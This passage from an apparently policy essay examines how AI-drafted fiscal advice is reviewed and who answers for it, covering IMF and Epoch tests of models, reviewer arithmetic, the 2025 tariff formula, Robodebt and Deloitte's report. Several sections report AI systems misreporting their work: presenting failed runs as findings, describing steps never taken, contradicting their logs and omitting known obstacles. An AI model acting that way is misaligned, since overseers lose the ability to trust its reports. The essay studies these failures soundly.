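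Persuasive writing could make errors harder to notice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The debaters and canvassers competed with the AI, so the result does not show that experts are easy to persuade. Nor does it show that an official with the data in front of her would accept a false costing. But it does mean that a convincing argument is poor evidence that a costing is right. An official who doubts a figure and asks the model to defend it may get a persuasive defence even if the figure is wrong.

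### How good AI is at economic analysis

The more often the AI is wrong, the more a reviewer has to catch. One of the closest tests to a finance ministry's work comes from the IMF. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026) tested how well OpenAI models could judge whether more than 500 IMF country reports covered the links between the financial system and the wider economy. The models rated the reports from 1 to 4 and answered 40 yes-or-no questions about them. Economists had rated the reports on the same scale and, from 2022, answered the same yes-or-no questions.

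On the 2024 reports, the three more advanced models matched the economists' answers on 76 to 81 per cent of the yes-or-no questions. For the ratings, Ganum and Atashbar counted a score of 3 or more as high. In 71 to 75 per cent of cases, the models agreed with the economists on whether a report scored high or low.

The best of those figures, 75 per cent, belongs to a model called o1, and most of its mistakes were in one direction. Working backwards from its published scores gives roughly the following picture for every 100 reports:

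| | o1 rated it high | o1 rated it low |
|---|---|---|
| Economists rated it high (55) | 50 | 5 |
| Economists rated it low (45) | 20 | 25 |

As a reviewer, o1 would have caught only 25 of the 45 weak reports, or 56 per cent. A model that rated every report high would have agreed with the economists 55 per cent of the time. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that developers' efforts to make models helpful may discourage criticism. They also suggest that the ratings may differ because economists compare reports with each other, while the model assessed each one alone.

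The economists' ratings are also judgements, and two economists would not always agree. The models tested are now old, and the newer ones among them generally did better than GPT-4o, the oldest. But leniency matters more in a reviewer than in an author, because a reviewer's job is to find weak work.

Newer models are much better but still make mistakes that take an expert to notice. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

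One of the failures would worry anyone who reviews costings. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the final report might have found that result interesting. A reviewer had to know how the experiment worked to see the mistake.

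In November, Epoch published a further round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the gap depends heavily on the job.

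AI does better in other tests. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes an OpenAI test in which experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, did about as well as people on government tasks. Epoch's test may be harsher because it measures whether an employer could use the work without changes. Two costings of the payroll tax cut could look equally good side by side even if one ignored the upper earnings limit.

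A test called AA-AnalystAgent is closer to the calculations in a costing. In one question, the model has to work out from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid health programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its accuracy on any single attempt must have been at least that high, but it gave at least one wrong answer to more than a third of the questions. An official who asked a question only once would not know whether she had received a wrong answer.

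### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose a finance ministry produces 200 costings a year, and 10 contain serious errors. A careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors misses 2, while one who relies too much on the AI and catches 40 per cent misses 6.

A second reviewer who also catches 80 per cent of errors, and works independently of the first, will find on average 1.6 of the 2 errors that the careful reviewer misses each year. That leaves about two errors every five years. If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the first, both errors remain each year.

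| Who checks the 200 costings | Serious errors left, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One over-reliant reviewer (catches 40%) | 6 |
| Two reviewers who each relax because of the other (40% each, independent) | 3.6 |
| One careful reviewer (catches 80%) | 2 |
| Two careful reviewers with the same blind spots | 2 |
| Two careful reviewers who work independently | 0.4 |

The second row shows how adding a second reviewer can make review worse. If two careful reviewers each become less careful because they expect the other to catch any mistakes, together they miss more than either would have missed alone.

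The figure of 0.4 is also optimistic. Errors that get past one capable person are probably harder to find than average, so the next person will usually catch fewer than 80 per cent of them. Reviewers also sometimes query sound work. If each wrongly queries 5 per cent of the 190 sound costings, one reviewer raises about 10 false alarms a year and two raise about 19. Staff have time to resolve these in an ordinary month, but not on the night before a budget.

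An AI checker could be a cheap second reviewer. If it caught 56 per cent of the remaining errors, as o1 did with weak IMF reports, it would cut the careful reviewer's 2 missed errors to about 0.9. But it would have to make different mistakes from both the human reviewer and the model that wrote the costing, so running the same model again is not enough. GPT-4.1 agreed with the economists on only 76 per cent of yes-or-no questions in 2024, yet when Ganum and Atashbar repeated their test on a sample of reports, it gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time. Most of its disagreements would therefore have recurred in a second run.

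AI reviewers can also be too generous to AI work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested whether AI judges could replace human evaluators of freelance projects completed by AI agents. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high, though the judge ranked the models in the right order. The judge had difficulty opening and inspecting the files in professional software, as did the AI workers. A model that misunderstands a tax rule when drafting a costing may repeat the mistake when checking one.

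Britain's Department for Transport combines the outputs of several AI models with human review. Its tool sorts public responses to consultations by theme, and assigns a theme to a response only if most of the language models it queries select that theme. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the tool uses Google's Gemini models, so they may make some of the same errors. The team focused its limited human review on the stage where AI proposes the list of themes, because an error there would affect every later step. A finance ministry could similarly have its experts focus on a few shared assumptions, such as how strongly people respond to tax, instead of spreading them across 200 finished notes.

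Shared blind spots are most serious when two institutions seem to agree independently. Suppose a government plans a £10 billion tax cut with a true multiplier of 0.33. The finance ministry and the central bank both ask the same language model for the multiplier and get 0.6. The ministry expects £6 billion of extra demand instead of £3.3 billion, and counts on tax revenue that will not arrive. The central bank expects the same extra demand and may set interest rates higher than necessary, which would slow the economy and reduce revenue further.

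If the central bank had used a separate model and got 0.33, somebody would probably have asked why the two figures differed. Because the figures match, officials may think they confirm each other. Switching one institution to another company's model might not help, since models from different companies often lean the same way on economic policy. A different kind of model, like the European Central Bank's forest model of inflation, is more likely to make different mistakes.

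This arithmetic is useful only if a ministry knows what share of errors its reviewers catch. Ordinary work will not reveal that share, because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. The ministry could estimate it by putting known errors into some draft costings and counting how many the reviewers find. The official on budget night might discover that she catches wrong totals but misses wrong earnings limits. Planted errors would also give her a better reason to look for mistakes, but someone would have to remove them before the notes went any further.

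### Where future reviewers come from

The official who thinks of testing an £80,000 salary probably learned to do so by building costings herself. Junior analysts clean the data and apply the tax rules, and a senior colleague sends the work back when they get something wrong. After a few years they know where each tax tends to cause problems. If a language model takes over that work, the ministry may save money now, but in ten years its senior officials may never have built a costing themselves, even if they have read hundreds.

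The loss would be slow and hard to see, because today's reviewers trained before the technology arrived. If the next generation caught 60 per cent of serious errors instead of 80, the number missed in 200 costings would double from 2 to 4. Better AI could offset this by making fewer errors, but if the remaining errors were subtle, reviewers would need more skill to find them.

The usual reply is that AI frees people for harder work. A report that the FDA produced with the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank, argues that AI could reduce routine administration and give civil servants more time for higher-value tasks. The Department for Education expects the same from its drafting tool. This argument has some merit, because copying figures between spreadsheets teaches an analyst very little, and a junior who gets the static costing in a minute could spend the afternoon testing how the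 answer changes if people work less.

The reply depends on whether managers use the saved time for checking. They could instead ask for five times as many costings or leave posts unfilled. The Copilot trial is a reason for caution, because the department found no evidence that the time people saved had raised productivity.

Both sides are making predictions about careers that have barely started. A ministry can reduce the risk without giving up the tools by having junior analysts complete some costings themselves before they see the AI's version. Comparing the two would help them learn to spot their own errors and the model's. This would take longer than accepting the AI's draft, and an independent fiscal institution with six or seven analysts may find the time hard to spare.

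### Testing a costing instead of reading its reasons

A reviewer who doubts a number will naturally ask where it came from, and economists expect an answer. In a speech reported by Finextra, Edward Robinson of Singapore's central bank quoted a former governor of the US Federal Reserve who said that forecasting with models should "start with a paradigm and end with a story". A language model can always provide a story, but the story may not describe how the model produced the number.

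In a recent test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, which produced 135 papers. Inc. Russia reports that about 114 of them failed a check for research integrity, most often because they described steps the systems had not carried out. Some gave figures that contradicted the systems' own logs, which a reviewer without the logs could not have seen. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact count is uncertain.

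In its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says these newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A model drafting a costing note might therefore not mention that it could not find the latest earnings survey and used an older one.

A model's stated reasons can still help reviewers find out whether it misunderstood the question. Ganum and Atashbar required their models to support each answer with a quotation and a justification. One question was whether a report covered financial policies beyond a given list. The models often answered yes because the report mentioned something like payment systems or financial technology, while the economists usually answered no because they had wanted a substantial discussion. Without the models' reasons, the economists would have found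 it harder to see what had gone wrong.

A model's stated confidence is a weaker guide. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence was 86 per cent, but it matched the economists only 76 per cent of the time. Its confidence was slightly lower on open-ended questions, where it also agreed with them less, so the scores could help a reviewer decide what to check first, but not what to leave unchecked.

The alternative is to test the calculation. For the faulty payroll tax costing, the official could begin with the inputs, tracing the tax thresholds, the earnings data and the assumed response to tax back to their sources to check that each is correct and up to date. They would all pass, because the error is that the calculation never uses the £50,270 limit. The note may even state that limit correctly.

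The official would find the fault with a sensitivity test, in which she changes one input and checks how the result changes. If she raises the upper limit from £50,270 to £60,000, more earnings fall inside the band and the cost of the tax cut should rise, but in the faulty version it stays the same. She does not need to understand how the language model works to know that something is wrong. The same test shows which assumptions matter most, and so which ones to spend the rest of the evening checking.

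Replication takes longer but can find errors that nobody thought to test for. Another analyst calculates the cost from the same data and tax rules without seeing the model's answer, then compares the two results. A study of 936 AI agents that carried out their own research projects, described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, supports repeating the work. Reviews that used only the text of the agents' papers overlooked errors in the code, and running the code on the data caught flaws those reviews had missed.

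All these tests require the ministry to keep the data, the code and the exact version of the model. They work much better on the static part of a costing than on the part that estimates how people will change their behaviour. An analyst who replicates the estimate of how much more people will work may take the same elasticity, 0.15, from the same 2013 review and get the same answer. To find out whether 0.15 is too low, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the costing, such as how people's hours changed after earlier tax cuts.

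## Who answers for advice an AI system helped to write

Suppose nobody finds better evidence, officials use the 0.15 in the costing, and the tax cut brings far fewer people into work than the Treasury predicted. A member of Parliament asks why officials used that number. If a language model suggested it, an official approved it and the chancellor announced the result, it is not obvious who should answer, or what would count as an answer.

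### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or a public agency, and a forum, such as a parliamentary committee, a court or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

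This usually happens in three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did, the two debate whether the explanation is good enough, and the forum reaches a judgement. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people compensation, and an audit office relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

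By this definition, a government that publishes all its costings is still not accountable for them if no forum examines them. Consulting the public in advance does not count either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done.

People often confuse accountability with causal responsibility, blame or legal liability. An analyst who typed 0.51 instead of 0.15 would have caused the error, but the chancellor would answer for it in Parliament. Blaming the chancellor might be unfair if she could not have spotted it. She would be legally liable only if a court could punish her or order her to pay, which is very unlikely over a forecast.

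AI can interrupt the process at any stage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens' stages to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and that some American courts consult when sentencing. The information stage is blocked because the tool's maker treats the method as a trade secret. There is little debate because no forum requires the maker or the court system to justify the tool's mistakes. The consequences stage works somewhat better, since several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools. Rost thinks the method is simple enough to audit and attributes the gap in accountability to institutions.

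Medical devices that contain AI do much better in the same assessment. Manufacturers must give the American regulator evidence, advisory committees discuss it, and the regulator can order a recall. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the comparison suggests that using AI does not by itself remove accountability.

For fiscal advice, debate is probably the weakest stage. An official can disclose that 0.15 came from a model, and a committee can criticise the chancellor for using it. But someone also has to explain why 0.15 was reasonable, and respond when the committee points out that the labour market has changed. An official who accepted the number because it came from the model cannot do that. She could use the model to produce a justification before the hearing, but it would not be the reason she used the number.

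### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He said each country's rate was half of what it imposed on American goods through tariffs and other barriers. A little over two hours later, the journalist James Surowiecki pointed out that the rates were actually based on each country's trade balance with the United States (Confino, 2025, *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated*).

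The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published the method, which the website RegFollower reproduced:

Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

Here m is US imports from a country and x is US exports to it, so x − m is negative when there is a trade deficit. Δτ is the change in the tariff, φ is the share of a tariff that is passed on to import prices, and ε measures how strongly imports respond to those prices. A tariff increase therefore raises import prices by φ × Δτ, which changes imports by ε × φ × Δτ × m. The formula finds the tariff increase at which this change is just large enough to eliminate the deficit.

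USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. (It had defined ε as a negative number, so it presumably meant −4. Taken literally, the published values would produce negative tariffs on countries with which America has a deficit.) Four times 0.25 is 1, so the two numbers cancel, leaving the trade deficit divided by imports. WBHM's *How much will tariffs raise prices?* works through the case of China. A 67 per cent tariff would raise prices by a quarter of that, or 16.75 per cent, and imports would fall by four times as much, or 67 per cent.

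For the European Union, a deficit of $235.6 billion divided by imports of $605.8 billion gives about 39 per cent. The administration halved each result, which gave the EU a rate of 20 per cent, and applied a minimum of 10 per cent.

USTR defended the approach by saying that calculating the effect of every foreign tariff, tax and regulation would be "complex, if not impossible", and that the trade deficit could stand in for all of them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, replied in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) that trade deficits also depend on factors such as international investment, supply chains and what each country is good at producing. AEI economists Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger also made a narrower objection, which applies even if one accepts the formula.

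Corinth and Veuger argued that φ should be about 0.945. USTR had cited research by the economist Alberto Cavallo and his co-authors, who found that tariffs passed almost fully into the prices importers pay but had a less clear effect on prices in shops. Corinth and Veuger concluded that USTR had used a figure for shop prices in a formula that needed one for import prices. With φ at 0.945, no country's tariff would exceed 14 per cent, and only 12 countries and territories would be above the 10 per cent minimum.

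The choice of ε matters as well. USTR's own note mentioned evidence that it is near 2 in the long run. For the EU, the four combinations give very different results:

| Response to prices (ε) | Feed-through to prices (φ) | Rate from the formula | After halving and the 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 78% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 21% | 10% |

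Confino (2025) reports in *Trump's tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations* that the White House replied that shop prices were the right measure because consumers respond to them, and that the tariffs should have been higher. An ε of 2 would support higher rates if φ stayed at 0.25. But the argument for shop prices conflicts with USTR's note, which defines φ as the effect on import prices and ε as the response to those prices. Cavallo said that it was not entirely clear how USTR had used his findings, and that his research pointed to a figure close to 1.

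Later data also support AEI. Brookings (2025) estimates that in 2025 a 10 per cent tariff raised prices at the border by 9 per cent, which would put φ at 0.9.

### Did a chatbot write it?

Within a day or so, people were asking chatbots for an easy way to set tariffs and getting much the same formula. Dawn reports that the technology site The Verge tried this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The site found the results largely similar to the White House's, according to Roberts (2025) in *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*. Some commentators treated this as close to proof that a chatbot had helped produce the White House's formula. An opinion article in Pursuit (2025), by a former Biden administration staffer, asks whether a ChatGPT prompt had derailed the global economy, then declares that "we are now governed by prompts".

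The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. In one widely shared prompt, quoted by DESIblitz, a user asked ChatGPT for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would put America on an even footing "when it comes to trade deficit", with a minimum of 10 per cent. The prompt therefore already contained the deficit and the minimum, and dividing the deficit by imports is the simplest way to turn it into a percentage. These tests also took place after the formula became public, so a chatbot with web search could have found it.

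How strongly the similarity suggests that officials used a chatbot depends on how likely they were to come up with the formula unaided. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots always give this formula, and that hurried officials told to base tariffs on trade deficits would come up with it half the time on their own. Seeing the formula would then only double the odds that they had used a chatbot. The odds would rise further if people rarely thought of it themselves, and a trade economist quoted by ABC News (2025) said that 99 per cent of his field had never seen such a formula. But whoever wrote the official formula may not have been a trade economist. ChatGPT's version also came with a warning, missing from the official one, that the method ignored much of how international trade works.

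The administration denied using AI, but the denial was narrow. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* reports an interview in which the commerce secretary was asked why the tariffs covered islands inhabited mainly by penguins. According to The Hill's *Lutnick says Trump tariffs on uninhabited islands*, the interviewer asked whether officials had used AI "to generate this". Lutnick said no, then explained that they had left no country off the list so that goods could not avoid the tariffs by passing through an exempt one. He did not discuss the formula. The islands are poor evidence of AI use, since a standard list of trading partners would include them.

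Nobody has shown who wrote the formula. The White House first credited the president's Council of Economic Advisers. Its chairman, Stephen Miran, said someone else in the administration had suggested it, according to AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong*. Kevin Hassett, another economic adviser, pointed to USTR, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied involvement. The Washington Post reported that Trump had personally insisted on using the formula. So it was fairly clear who decided to use it, but not who had chosen the value 0.25 or could defend it.

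An audit trail, meaning a record of the model, inputs, instructions, outputs and human changes behind a piece of advice, would have settled much of this. It could have shown who proposed 0.25, and whether they had misread Cavallo's research or picked the number because it cancelled the 4. Derek Scissors, another AEI economist, believed that officials had rigged the calculation to produce high tariffs. That would raise the question of whether they had misled the public, whereas a misreading would call for better checking. But even a careful record might miss a question that somebody typed into a chatbot on their own phone, so it could more easily prove that officials had used AI than that they had not.

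Critics found the disputed value of φ within two days without an audit trail, because they had the formula, the data and the final rates. The National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs* also objects to using a single year's trade figures, since some countries' rates change considerably with a five-year average. It notes that oil exports pushed up Iraq's rate even though the tariff exempted oil, so the higher rate fell on Iraq's other exports. All these criticisms would be equally valid whether an economist, a politician or a chatbot had written the formula.

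### What became of the tariffs

On 9 April, a week after the announcement, Trump paused the rates above 10 per cent for every country except China. He later changed many of them through trade deals. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs by six votes to three (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). The court held that the emergency powers law Trump had relied on does not allow a president to impose tariffs.

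Trump replaced the struck-down IEEPA tariffs with a general 10 per cent tariff under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) explains that a trade court found the new tariff unlawful too, but the ruling was narrow and an appeals court suspended it. The tariff has since expired.

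The government estimated that it would owe importers about $166 billion in refunds, including refunds of other tariffs imposed under the emergency law. By late October 2026 it had validated nearly $138 billion of that, though validated refunds have not necessarily been paid, and an appeal over the scope of the refunds continues, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*.

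These enormous consequences did not depend on the quality of the advice. The court decided whether the president had the power to impose tariffs, and would have ruled the same way if φ had been 0.945. Taxpayers fund the refunds, and nobody has had to justify using 0.25 to a body that could demand an answer.

To judge the policy by its results, a forum would also need to know the policy's aim. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) examine eight reasons that officials gave for the tariffs, including reducing trade deficits and raising revenue. These two conflict, since a tariff that eliminates imports collects no money on them. With eight aims to choose from, officials can defend almost any outcome as a success.

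### Robodebt, a simple rule that nobody stopped

Accountability can fail even when a system is easy to understand. Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI, and its central rule was simple. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits by taking their annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so averaging annual income produced false debts. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. The system would average his annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treat him as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while he was unemployed. It might then demand some of his benefits back. People who received these demands had to prove the system wrong, often with payslips several years old.

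In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 470,000 wrongful debts. The causes were clear by then, but it was still unclear who was responsible. A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging method was probably unlawful, and that departments had misled the ombudsman who investigated complaints in 2017. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected this finding.

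Bovens calls the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands". A policy passes through so many committees and desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and some of the people involved have left by the time it fails. He says a forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all the others, or each person in proportion to what they did. Australian courts dealt with the government as a whole, which got people their money back without establishing who had ignored the legal advice. The royal commission later examined individuals, which took far longer and depended on old emails and memos.

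Drafting with a language model adds another stage at which a warning can be lost. If a model had drafted the 2015 proposal and left out the lawyers' warning, the commission would have had to work out whether anyone gave the model the legal advice, whether the model left it out despite having it, or whether an official deleted the warning afterwards. The commission could not have distinguished between these possibilities without the prompts and drafts. But even a perfect record would have been of limited use while the departments were misleading the ombudsman.

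### Advice that a government buys

Using consultants further complicates accountability, because they work for a different organisation from the one that uses their advice. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department for about A$440,000. It reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements.

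Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in the court case over Robodebt. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. The firm also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

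That reassurance is hard to assess. The recommendations could be sound despite some false references, but readers can no longer assume that they were based on the evidence. Invented references are also among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can look for the publication. If GPT-4o had instead given a wrong account of how jobseekers respond to penalties, the report could have shown no sign of the error.

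The refund settled a contractual dispute between a supplier and its customer. It did not make Deloitte answerable to the jobseekers affected by the system, or to Parliament for what the department did with the advice. The department remained answerable for that and could not pass the duty to a contractor. Three IMF lawyers, Liu, Gullo and Bechara, make the same argument about central banks in *AI and Central Banks*. They write that an institution remains responsible for its core functions when it delegates work, and they compare AI suppliers to other outside contractors. They doubt that contract law and claims for damages could provide a general enough answer, partly because the rules differ between countries.

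### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that nobody, including the makers of a learning machine, fully controls or foresees what it will do. On this view, the machine cannot be responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve praise or punishment.

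The usual view is that the minister or central bank governor who signs a decision remains answerable for it, whether a person or an AI system wrote the advice.

How far this reply succeeds depends on whether responsibility, in Matthias's claim about control, means blame or accountability. The claim is plausible for blame, since it would be unfair to condemn a chancellor for an error she could not have discovered. It is false for accountability, because ministers routinely answer for things they did not know about, done by officials they have never met. Bovens describes this as the standard arrangement in most public organisations, and as especially dominant in political systems like Britain's. A chancellor can therefore owe Parliament an explanation even if she does not deserve blame.

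A language model's errors are partly foreseeable. An official cannot predict which costings it will get wrong, but she knows that it will get some wrong. She also controls whether to use it, what to check and whether to approve the result. If she sends 200 unread costings to the chancellor, it is reasonable to blame her for the ones that are wrong, much as we would blame a driver who crashed with his eyes shut. This argument weakens as the errors become harder to find. A careful official with enough time might still miss an error that no reasonable check would have caught, and then there may be nobody to blame.

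Few people dispute that today's models cannot themselves be accountable. A government can withdraw a model, as American jurisdictions have withdrawn sentencing tools, and that may prevent further errors. But the model loses no salary or reputation. The prospect of a difficult hearing might make an official more careful, but nothing suggests that the prospect of withdrawal would do the same for a model.

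So where a gap in responsibility exists, it is mainly that no one can fairly be blamed. This matters less in public finance than after a fatal accident, because when a tax policy fails, voters need someone to explain and fix it more than they need someone to punish. The same gap exists with human advice when a forecast turns out badly despite everyone's best efforts.

The reply about signatures also has a weakness, because a signature establishes who must answer for a decision but not whether they can explain it. Trump signed the tariff order, so he was clearly answerable for it, yet the public still did not get a coherent explanation of φ. A governor who signs a decision based on an AI forecast could be in the same position if she can tell a committee only that the model usually performs well. Liu and colleagues set a more demanding test, arguing that central banks should be able to explain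 in plain terms how they used an AI system and how far its output influenced the decision.

It can also be unfair on the person who signs. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A junior official who has ten minutes to approve an AI costing could easily end up in this role, while the manager who set the deadline is not questioned. Under Bovens' fourth approach, forums judge each person by what they contributed, so they would question that manager as well. This approach is slow and needs good records, which is one reason forums usually begin with the minister.

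### When central bankers lose their legal protection

Officials who might have to pay damages for a wrong decision have a reason to check it, but also a reason to avoid difficult decisions. Many countries therefore protect central bankers from being sued. Khan (2018), in *Legal Protection*, examined the central bank laws of 143 countries and monetary unions for the IMF. Of these laws, 76 mentioned liability, and 43 of the 76 explicitly excluded some of it. Khan argues that this protection supports a central bank's independence, while liability in certain cases helps keep it accountable.

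The protection usually has limits. Kosovo's law, for example, protected central bank staff for anything they did in the course of their duties, unless it involved intentional wrongdoing or gross neglect. Other laws protect people who act "in good faith", which broadly means honestly and for the purpose the law intended.

In Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks*, IMF lawyers Marianne Bechara, Alessandro Gullo and Federica Giordano warn that immunities and good-faith protections may come under strain if officials rely on AI without meaningful oversight. The concern makes sense because these protections exist to let officials exercise judgement without fear, and an official who simply passes on an AI system's answer may not have exercised any judgement.

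A bank supervisor might close a small bank because an AI system rates it insolvent, when the bank is sound and the system has counted one of its debts twice. If the supervisor examined the accounts, questioned the rating and still missed the error, she made the kind of honest mistake the law is meant to protect. If she approved the closure without opening the accounts, the bank's owners could argue that she committed gross neglect. The outcome would depend on the wording of the country's law and how its courts interpret it. An official can act honestly and still be careless, so a law that protects good faith might cover her, while a law that excludes gross neglect would not.

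The threat of a lawsuit is more realistic in bank supervision than in setting interest rates. The owners of a closed bank can be identified and their loss measured, whereas an interest rate that is slightly too high harms millions of people a little, and none of them could easily prove what would have happened otherwise. Khan found that when IMF advisers raised liability problems with governments, most of the cases concerned financial supervision. A poor tax costing is more like a poor interest rate decision, so fear of a lawsuit will give finance ministry officials little reason to check costings carefully.

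Removing protection from everyone who uses AI would also be a mistake. In Kosovo, central bank staff had to pay their own legal costs until a court cleared them, which could take a long time. An official who faced those costs might ignore an AI warning about a failing bank even when the warning was more reliable than her own judgement. The IMF lawyers are concerned about unsupervised reliance on AI, and a bank supervisor who recorded what she checked and why she agreed with the rating would have evidence to show a court.

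## Whether rule by AI advice can be democratically legitimate

An official who checked an AI system's advice and kept records to prove it can defend her conduct to a court or a committee. But having checked the advice does not entitle her to decide who pays more tax. That depends on whether the decision procedure is legitimate. A procedure is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept its decisions, including ones they dislike.

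### A budget that nobody reads

Suppose an AI system writes a country's whole budget and parliament approves it every year without reading it. The results are excellent, and most citizens polled a few years later say that each budget served their own priorities better than anything the parties had proposed. The finance minister signs the budgets, answers questions about them and would lose her job if one went badly wrong.

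Suppose an AI system gives good budget advice, someone is accountable for it, and parliament approves the resulting budget without reading it. The budget cuts a tax credit, and a bus driver loses £600. In an ordinary democracy, the winning side could tell him that his representatives argued his case but lost the vote, and that he can try again at the next election. Here, nobody argued his case, and a new parliament would also approve the next budget unread. The minister can tell him only that the system's recommendations usually please most people.

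If members of parliament instead read the same budget, argued about it for a month and passed it unchanged, the driver would still lose £600 and the budget would be no better. But he would have more reason to accept it, because people he can vote out would have chosen it. Even if they had amended it and made it slightly worse, he might still have more reason to accept it than the unread version.

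Accountability alone does not make rule by AI advice democratically legitimate. A court could force the company that built the system to explain every line of the budget, and fine it for mistakes, but that would not give the company the right to set taxes.

Members of real parliaments also vote on policies they have not had time to check. Few members of the House of Commons, for example, had time to check the costing of the 2023 payroll tax cut. However, the chancellor had chosen the cut and given his reasons, the opposition could attack them, and voters could remove his party, as they did in 2024.

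Some philosophers would call the imaginary system legitimate because they judge a procedure purely by its results. John Danaher, another philosopher, thinks both results and procedure matter. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he argues that someone who cared only about accurate verdicts could defend treating witnesses cruelly if it produced better evidence. He also rejects judging by procedure alone, which could justify a disastrous decision because everyone had a respectful hearing.

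### Why competence is not a title to rule

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give the example of a careful investor whose friend spends on impulse and takes foolish risks. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but has no right to take it over. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that research on automated decisions often overlooks this, and treats accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency as if it settled who may hold power. Those qualities concern how someone uses power, which is a separate question from who may hold it.

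A decision can deserve obedience even when the person who made it had no right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. Similarly, the bus driver may have good reason to pay his taxes, because hospitals need the money, even if nobody properly authorised the budget.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to make power over other people legitimate. The first is consent, which must be informed and voluntary, but nobody can opt out of income tax. The second is public reason, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, which requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. That might rule out a special tax on one religion, but reasonable people will still disagree about whether the top rate should be 57 or 73 per cent. They are more hopeful about the third, democratic authorisation, in which every citizen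 has equal influence over the decision.

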